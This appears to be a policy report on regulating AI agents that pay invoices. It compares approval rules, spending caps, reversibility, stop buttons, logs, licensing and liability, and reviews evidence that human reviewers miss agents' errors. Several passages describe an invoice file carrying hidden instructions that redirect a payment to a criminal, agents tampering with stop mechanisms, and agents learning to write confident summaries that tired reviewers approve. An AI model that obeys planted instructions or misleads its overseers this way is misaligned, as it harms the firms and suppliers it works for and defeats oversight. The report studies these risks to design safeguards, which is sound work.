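If adoption is irreversible, learning favours a partial rollout. With the same benefit and damage but a 30% chance of harm, officials who cannot learn should allow full use. Officials who can learn should allow about 58% of full use in the first period and expand if no harm appears. At a 35% chance of harm, learning raises the best first-period level from zero to about 46% of full use.

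Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can learn without using the technology. The table gives his results for the first period, relative to a world in which nobody learns. Officials are "optimistic" if they would allow AI on present evidence and "pessimistic" if they would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
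| Officials learn from use | Faster adoption | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Officials learn in the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans thinks studying a product in the lab works well when it behaves in the world much as it does in tests, as many physical products do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

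### Which model fits which agents

Agents that pay invoices fit Gans's model more closely. Their mistakes depend on the firm around them, as Anthropic's vending machine experiment showed, and most firms could still restore human review. But officials learn nothing from the agents' use if companies keep the results to themselves, so this argument also depends on a duty to report incidents.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and that regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs. A tax on expected harm then fails, because its effect depends on those beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the regulator should instead either approve a release or require a trial with a limited group, and use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They cite Anthropic's restricted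 release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a trial of this kind, though Anthropic chose the limits itself.

Automated AI research fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model better in one respect, because its worst outcome is irreversible and would be more damaging with more capable systems. Their assumption about learning fits less well, because a company learns a great deal by running research agents, but each run may also produce a stronger model.

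*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which officials adjust as evidence arrives. The paper proves that no other policy gives a better worst-case result when officials do not know how a firm learns or how strongly it favours risk. Among policies with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one that officials would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes that officials can already work out the best path from what they know, so it supports this type of rule but does not show where to set the cap.

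### Numbers that nobody has yet

Officials could estimate the cost of an approval requirement from wages and the time each check takes. Before arguing about timing, they should also measure how many errors reviewers catch. The example assumes that the rule prevents 80% of the harm, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A rule that prevented 13.6% of the harm would save at most $5.4 million a year, so at a cost of $10 million it would not be worth having this year or next.

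Research on forests supports the same conclusion. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It found only a handful of attempts to measure option value.

Several other numbers are still guesses:

- The harm that unsupervised agents do to people outside the firm, and the odds that it is much worse than it looks. The 4, the 40 and the equal odds in the example are invented.
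- How much officials would learn in a year, with a rule and without one.
- How much less effective a rule becomes with each year of delay. Past reversals varied too much to suggest a figure.
- How likely lawmakers are to repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

For these, a lawmaker can work backwards. At a cost of $20 million, they only need to know whether a late rule would prevent more or less than 68% of the harm.

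Limits on AI research also depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which is unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a government that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year. His example uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In this example, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which would take at least 17 of the 30 available months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

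Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity. Different guesses about it largely explain why Amodei and Lifland disagree over how long a slowdown must last.

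## Choosing limits on what agents may do for customers

In the two-year example, lawmakers were considering a rule that a person must approve payments, which is one of the more expensive limits they could choose. There are at least seven others, some of which cost a firm very little and could start within weeks. The limits also catch different errors, so the choice depends on which errors are likely and who would pay for them.

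### Five errors by a purchasing agent

Suppose the firm that pays 10,000 invoices a month also lets its agent order the goods. In its first year the agent makes five errors:

1. It pays the same $1,500 invoice twice.
2. A criminal hides instructions in an invoice file, and the agent sends $40,000 to the criminal's bank account.
3. After a software fault, it orders the same $90 batch of printed labels 3,000 times in six hours overnight, at a cost of $270,000.
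4. It misreads a contract and deducts $5 from every invoice, which takes $50,000 a month from suppliers.
5. It rejects a small supplier's invoices as duplicates, and the supplier goes without $8,000.

The double payment, the fraud and the order loop cost the firm money, so it has reason to guard against them even without a law. The deductions and the unpaid supplier cost it nothing at first, and it even gains from the deductions. The share of a loss that falls on outsiders (four-fifths in the earlier invoice example) therefore varies widely between kinds of error.

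| Limit | What officials would measure | Who complies | Main cost to the firm | Rough time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for listed actions | Share of listed actions with a recorded approval | Deployer, using a step the developer builds | Staff time and delay | Months |
| Ceiling on autonomy | Level the agent reaches in tests | Developer and deployer | Staff involved throughout the work | A year or more |
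| Cap on spending or speed | Dollars or actions per hour | Deployer and its payment provider | Interruptions in busy periods | Weeks |
| Duty to keep actions reversible | Share of actions that staff can undo in a set time | Deployer, with its bank and suppliers | Slower payments | Months or longer |
| Power to stop the agent | Time from order to halt in a drill | Developer and deployer | Drills and unfinished work | Weeks |
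| Logs and identification | Share of actions an auditor can trace | Developer and deployer | Storage and sample checks | Months |
| Licence before release | Results of safety tests | Developer | Later access to new models | A year or more |
| Liability | Losses that victims can prove | Whoever the law names | Damages or insurance | At once under existing law |

### Approval for listed actions

The cost of an approval requirement depends mostly on which actions need approval. Checking all 10,000 invoices costs $30,000 a month. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, and these are 2% of invoices, the checks cost $600 a month. The firm might also have to phone a supplier whenever its bank details change. At 15 minutes a call and 100 calls a month, that adds $1,500 a month, or $36,000 over two years, which is worth paying if it prevents one $40,000 fraud in that time.

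There is some agreement on what to list. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on AI safety that produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites a Singaporean government framework under which approval should be required for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits. These triggers would cover the fraud, and would cover the order loop if the software flagged 3,000 identical orders as unusual.

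They would probably miss the other three errors. The double payment and the deductions look like ordinary business. The agent's mistake with the unpaid supplier was withholding a payment, which an approval list for payments does not cover. A lawmaker who wants to protect suppliers should add invoice rejections to the list. If the agent rejects 1% of invoices, checking those costs only $300 a month.

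Many products already have an approval step. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked its user to confirm actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let a person change the details of an action instead of only approving or refusing it, which would help when an order has the right product but the wrong quantity.

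As with Claude Code, the main weakness is that people stop reading the requests. Google DeepMind has warned that attackers could exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### Letting approval loosen as agents prove reliable

Bengio and colleagues want developers to use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They add that regulation does not yet reflect this approach and that no agreed standard of proof exists.

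Such a standard would be easy to meet for some payments and very hard for others. If reviewers check *n* payments and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an agent gets fewer than one payment in a thousand wrong therefore takes 3,000 checks without an error. The firm could do that in nine days for ordinary invoices. It makes only 200 payments a month above $10,000, so checking 3,000 of those would take 15 months. Developers release new models every few months, and the firm could have to restart the count with each one, so it might never qualify to stop checking its largest payments.

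A developer could speed this up by pooling the records of 100 firms, which together would make 3,000 large payments in about five days. But Anthropic's vending machine did well in one office and badly in another, so a pooled record might be a poor guide to how an agent would do at a particular firm. Pooling makes most sense for firms that use the same accounting software and similar contracts.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

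Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, probably the best-known law on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy.

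Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires advance confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that pays every invoice on its own could therefore satisfy Article 14 if a competent supervisor understood it and could stop it and reverse its payments.

The article may not apply to invoice agents. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article would normally not cover a product sold only for that purpose. A general-purpose agent doing the same job could count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, unless its developer had ruled out risky uses. The rules for the same error could therefore depend on which kind of agent made it.

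### Ceilings on autonomy

A ceiling sets the highest level of autonomy that agents may have in a sector. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a ceiling at level 4 is much the same as an approval requirement. At level 3, the agent would have to consult a clerk during the work. Even one minute of consultation per invoice would cost the firm $10,000 a month and might prevent none of the five errors, because an agent that has not detected a mistake has no reason to ask about it.

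Upper limits on what agents may do make more sense where the job is narrow and errors are very serious. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators tend to require tests and certificates before anyone uses machines such as self-driving cars. Agents are harder to certify because customers can adapt the same product to many kinds of work.

The strictest proposal would apply in every sector. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and argue that less autonomous agents offer many of the benefits with less risk. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000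 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other systems.

That example is a strong argument against letting software launch weapons, where a single error could be catastrophic, but a weak one against letting it handle invoices. The proposed line is also hard to draw, because coding agents routinely write and run code, and whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well their developers confine them. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that such confinement can fail. A ban on building these agents would have one practical advantage over a limit on their use, because no deployer could switch the ban off. But it would also rule out uses where an error does little harm.

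### Caps on spending and speed

A cap limits how much an agent may spend, or how many actions it may take, in a given period. Card companies already offer spending limits, so a cap is among the cheapest options, but it is easy to set badly. If the average invoice is $1,000, the firm spends about $500,000 each working day, so a daily cap high enough for normal business would let the entire $270,000 order loop through.

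A cap on orders per hour works much better here. The firm normally places about 60 orders an hour, and during the loop the agent placed 500. If the agent has to stop after 100 orders in an hour until a person restarts it, the loop ends after 12 minutes and costs $9,000. If the cap only slows the agent to 100 orders an hour, the loop can run all night and cost $54,000.

Caps do nothing about errors that an agent makes at normal speed, including the other four. A firm could also get around a cap on each agent by running ten agents, so the cap should apply to the firm's whole account.

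### Reversible actions and the power to stop

A duty to keep actions reversible would require the firm to hold each payment for, say, a day and to order goods only if it can cancel the order. At 5% annual interest, waiting one day for $1,500 costs a supplier about 21 cents, far less than a check that costs $3. The cost is higher for a firm that has promised payment within minutes.

Bengio and colleagues describe Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together. This works for changes to a firm's own records, but software alone cannot recall money from a criminal's account, so a duty to make payments reversible also depends on banks and suppliers.

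Delaying payments by a day only postpones errors and fraud unless someone uses the time to catch them. The firm could have software look for duplicates among the held payments. Whenever a supplier's bank details change, it could also write to the address it had on file before the change, so that the supplier has a day to report any fraud.

Lawmakers could also use reversibility to decide which agents need stricter rules. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the European Commission's science and ethics advisers recommended in November stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

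Stopping an agent is easier than undoing what it has done. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to put the stop mechanism outside the part of the system that makes the agent's decisions, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. They also recommend steps short of a full shutdown. In a framework from IBM, the agent is first slowed down, then cut off from sensitive resources, and shut down completely only in critical cases. Officials could test these controls by ordering a stop without warning and timing it.

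At the firm, a stop button would have helped only with the order loop, and only if someone had been awake to press it. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause new errors. An agent that has sent a payment but not recorded it may pay again when it restarts. Unless the current invoice is the problem, it is safer to let the agent finish that invoice before pausing.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a federal bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That power is meant for catastrophes and would be a poor response to a wrong payment, because shutting down a model that thousands of firms rely on would also stop their correct payments.

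### Logs and identification

Of all these limits, logs offer the best chance of discovering the $5 deductions, though they do not prevent errors. If a clerk checks 50 random invoices against their contracts each month, the deduction will show up in every one. The check costs $150 and would end an error that takes $50,000 a month from suppliers. Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If the agent pays twice for one invoice in a thousand, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including a double payment.

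Identification links each action to an agent and its owner, so a supplier that goes unpaid knows where to complain and whom to sue.

Records of an agent's actions are more reliable than its explanations for them. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A logging rule should therefore require firms to keep the invoice, the contract and the payment record, whether or not the agent also provides an explanation.

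Firms also have to look at their logs. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, businesses that use agents are already expected under British guidance on consumer law to have people regularly review the agents' performance, including how they handle refunds and complaints, and to fix problems promptly.

### What British regulators require under existing law

That guidance comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together on them. It relies on powers the regulators already have, so Parliament does not need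 to act first.

When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain on 24 November, the CMA gave more detail on what suppliers must do. They must make sure consumers can easily control what an agent can access and how autonomous it is, explain the risks clearly, and offer fair terms (CMA, 2026). Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier, and it changed its terms after talks with the regulator. In this case, existing law was enough to improve a product.

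This approach lets users decide how much autonomy an agent has. The CMA encourages people to check an agent's approval settings regularly, but many Claude Code users turned approvals off. British consumer law also would not normally help a company that pays the wrong invoice, or the company's suppliers, because it protects consumers.

Regulators also depend on companies coming to them early. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the forum complained that such contact "has not been consistently early or open" (Loosemore 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore adds that no senior figure in government has said how public services will deal with agents acting for citizens.

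### Approval before release in three US bills

Members of the US Congress have proposed a different kind of approval, in which the government checks a model before anyone can use it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

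Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest licensing rule, under which developers would have to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

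The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The case for licensing rests mainly on distrust of the companies. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). They want independent evaluation of models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. This requirement would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

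A licensing law could also be clearer than current practice. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could address Dean Ball's complaint about that practice by making the criteria for approval public.

A licence would do little to prevent the purchasing agent's errors. Evaluators could test how well a model resists hidden instructions, which might have prevented the fraud. But the order loop came from a software fault, and the other three errors depended on the firm's own records, contracts and suppliers, which no evaluator would see before release. Licensing is a way to control what the most capable models can do, so lawmakers who want to control what a firm's agent does with its suppliers' money need a different kind of rule.

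### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Liability law can apply to agents without a list of forbidden actions. If a firm's agent rejects a valid invoice, the supplier can usually sue the firm for the debt without explaining how the mistake happened. Claims for other kinds of harm are harder. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. An AI agent chooses how to reach the goal its user sets, so it may do something that nobody foresaw.

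Those who could have prevented the harm may have known too little to do so. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use the model. The companies that adapt the model for particular jobs often have less technical skill. The firm using the agent knows its business best, but it may never hear about flaws that others have found. Reed and colleagues would keep that firm primarily responsible, while making the others answer for the risks they create and could control. Microsoft helped fund their research, though their conclusion would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

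The SAFE AI Act would deal with part of this problem by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues report. Suppliers that lost money to the $5 deductions might then have a claim against the developer. The firm is a customer, so it would probably have to rely on its contract. However, a developer could end up paying for the firm's mistake in setting up its agent.

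The European Union, by contrast, has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, AIhub notes. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

In a 2025 policy brief, the think tank interface proposes moving liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars. This could give a firm using an agent another reason to dismiss its human reviewers, since making the agent more autonomous would reduce the firm's liability. The developer could respond by charging more for unsupervised use. The law could also prevent this by keeping the firm liable whenever it had switched off a safeguard.

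### Which errors each limit would catch

| Limit | Double payment | Fraud | Order loop | $5 deductions | Unpaid supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $10,000 and for new bank details | No | Yes, if the reviewer notices | No | No | Only if rejections are listed |
| Ceiling at level 3 | Only if the agent asks | Only if the agent asks | Only if the agent asks | Only if the agent asks | Only if the agent asks |
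| Stop after 100 orders an hour | No | No | Yes, after $9,000 | No | No |
| One day to cancel or recall | Yes, with a duplicate check | Yes, if the supplier is warned | Yes, if found by morning | No | No |
| Stop button | No | No | Yes, if someone is watching | No | No |
| Logs with monthly samples | Sometimes, afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Yes, within a month | After a complaint |
| Licence for the model | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |
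| Liability to third parties | No | No | No | Weakly, as few sue over $5 | Yes, through a claim for the debt |

### Limits on autonomy compared with liability alone

The argument for relying on liability alone is that firms know far more than lawmakers about their own costs and errors. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100,000 wrong, an error costs $1,500 and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. A $3 review then prevents less than one cent of expected loss. A rule requiring approval of every payment would force the firm to keep the review anyway, while a firm liable for all the harm would sensibly drop it. Liability also covers mistakes nobody thought to list, and lawmakers do not have to rewrite it for each new kind of agent.

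The argument for limits is that liability fails when victims do not notice the harm or the defendant cannot pay. Many suppliers would not notice a $5 deduction, and those that did would rarely sue over it. However, a regulator or a group claim could recover the money for all of them.

Ability to pay matters most when many agents fail at once. Suppose a start-up's faulty update sends the agents of 1,000 firms into the same order loop, causing $270 million in losses. If the start-up has $20 million, it can pay about seven cents on the dollar, however strict the law is. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* describes two possible remedies, compulsory insurance for organisations that deploy certain high-risk systems or a shared compensation fund. Bengio and colleagues say that methods of pricing such risks are only beginning to develop. A cap on speed is simpler and, in this case,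 makes liability work better. If each agent stops after 100 orders, the losses fall to $9 million, which the start-up could pay in full.

For agents that buy goods and pay invoices, the best combination is probably liability for harm to outsiders, a cap that stops runaway agents, and spot-checked logs. Requiring approval for payments adds less than its prominence in the debate suggests, because it mainly protects the payer, who already has a reason to be careful. The requirement is more useful for personal agents such as Muse and Dots. Their users also bear their own losses, but the seller chooses the default settings and knows much more about what can go wrong.

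## Checking that required human review works

An approval requirement helps only if the reviewer notices bad actions and can refuse them. A firm can easily prove that somebody clicked "approve", but the record looks the same whether that person studied the action or barely glanced at it. Legal provisions such as Article 14 of the AI Act set out what overseers must be able to do, but in tests people have mostly done these things poorly.

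### How a reviewer can be present and still miss the error

Reviewers often have too many cases to examine each one properly. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Most believed their managers were making the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who is supposed to review every candidate but concentrates on those the software marks green, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person formally made them.

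Users of AI agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and their users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

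More time would not solve everything, because people also tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of that group's recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably larger.

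Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but does not protect them enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 images, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals.

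Some reviewers see a problem and go along with it anyway. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and were told that it did. They were as likely to follow that advice as others were to follow a fair AI. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour faces a similar conflict.

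### What happens when people supervise agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, they fixed 10 of 36 hidden mistakes (28%). After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51%).

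Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could have found the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed a mistake but didn't realise what it meant.

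Asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped either, because participants who missed a mistake rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

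Participants also seemed to relax quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, human review may work poorly at firms that buy reliable agents, because their reviewers will see hundreds of correct actions between errors.

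A clearer display of an agent's work may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research first watched people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The team later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

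### Officials who overrule algorithms

Volunteers in a laboratory may take less care than officials whose decisions affect real people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied American judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode its recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that human review is working well.

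*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes child-welfare workers whose review reduced the effect of software errors. The workers used a risk score to help screen calls about possible neglect or abuse, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. They were free to disagree with the scores and often did. They could also look up a family's correct history in the data system, which gave them an independent way to notice that a score was wrong. Access to the contract and the delivery record would similarly let an invoice clerk check an agent's work without relying on the agent's summary.

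### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them, and that the policies make matters worse because promising human oversight makes it acceptable to adopt a system that nobody would trust on its own.

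Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they aren't allowed to affect any sentence, and that if they are, judges' discretion doesn't make the scores more accurate.

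Oversight rules also shift blame onto the people who are meant to check the software. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software made a false match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose to put the software into use, more responsible than the officers.

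Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before starting. Public approval would be far too slow to require of every firm that wants an agent to pay its bills, but the demand for evidence would work well for firms. A firm that relies on human review to satisfy a rule should have to show that its reviewers catch errors. Otherwise, after the next large fraud, the firm will most likely dismiss a clerk who had about a minute to spot it.

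### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on how agents wear reviewers down

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who judge one score at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the problem worse, because supervising them erodes the abilities people need to supervise. Margaret Mitchell also led the 2025 paper that opposed fully autonomous agents. The 2026 paper implies that keeping a person in charge is not an easy answer to the earlier paper's objections.

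The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983. A machine that handles all the routine work leaves its operator out of practice for the rare cases it can't handle, which demand the most skill. An agent's reviewer also has to follow its plan, choice of tools and output, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers come to approve out of habit. Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. Agents could then learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

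Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, at centres that introduced AI assistance in 2021. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, when the doctors worked without AI, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 procedures after it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is less evidence for the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call only a potential one.

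They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan. This distinction is fair, but the coding experiment gives the objection some support. Participants caught nearly twice as many mistakes after seeing their results. This suggests that reviewers can improve when they learn what they missed, although most reviewers of real agents never find out.

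### Giving reviewers fewer and better cases

The best reply to both papers is that firms usually ask for review in a way that almost guarantees it will fail. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request making the next approval a little more automatic. On this model, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions.

Suppose a reviewer has 400 payments to check in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each, and catches 30% of errors. With four errors a day, the reviewer catches 1.2 on average. Now suppose software picks out the 80 riskiest payments, so the reviewer has six minutes for each and catches 60% of the errors among them. If three of the four errors are among the 80, the reviewer catches 1.8 on average, but if only one is, the average falls to 0.6. The benefit of risk-based checkpoints therefore depends on how well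 the software chooses payments, and a firm should still sample the ones that nobody reviews.

AI can also help with the review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians, in which three of six recommendations again contained errors. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group. The gain is about half the drop in scores that errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If all three rating models shared ChatGPT's error, the traffic light would do little to help physicians catch it and might make it harder to spot.

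Firms could also choose better reviewers, but they can find them only by testing people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 10% of judges made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### An inspector's procedure

An inspector can test a firm's human review with four measurements.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Why it is not enough alone |
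|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Less time than a careful check takes | A slow reviewer may be doing something else |
| Refusal rate | No refusals over several weeks | The agent may be very good, or the refusals may be wrong |
| Share of planted errors caught | A rate too low to justify the review | It depends on which errors the inspector plants |
| Power to stop | Refused actions go ahead, or refusals count against staff | A reviewer with full authority may still notice nothing |

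At 72 seconds per payment, the reviewer in the example cannot be doing the three-minute check the firm may have described to the inspector. At three minutes each, one reviewer could check only 160 payments a day, so checking 400 would take two and a half reviewers.

The refusal rate takes longer to interpret. If 1% of payments are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those, the inspector should expect about 1.2 correct refusals a day. Even then, about 30% of days would have none. A month with none would mean either that the agent makes far fewer errors than the firm thinks or that nobody is really checking. The inspector should also read a sample of the refusals, since a reviewer could reach any target by refusing good payments.

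Planting errors answers most of the questions that the first two measurements leave open. If the inspector adds 20 false payments to the queue, with a safeguard that stops the money from leaving, and the reviewer finds six, the catch rate is 30%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to 21% to 40%. Spreading the 20 errors over a couple of weeks is better than planting them all in one day, which would make errors six times as common as usual and might put the reviewer on guard. If software decides which payments need review, the inspector should plant the errors before that step, so that the test covers the software too.

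The firm should not choose the errors planted to test its reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed between 8% and 75% of mistakes, depending on the task, so a firm could pass almost any test by planting easy ones.

The inspector can test whether the reviewer has the power to stop a payment by having the reviewer refuse one and checking whether it is still blocked an hour later. The inspector can also ask who can overturn a refusal and what happened to the last few people who refused a payment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the work they approve, and that firms drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

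Much of this is already official advice in Britain. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge decisions, and to log each override and the reason for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

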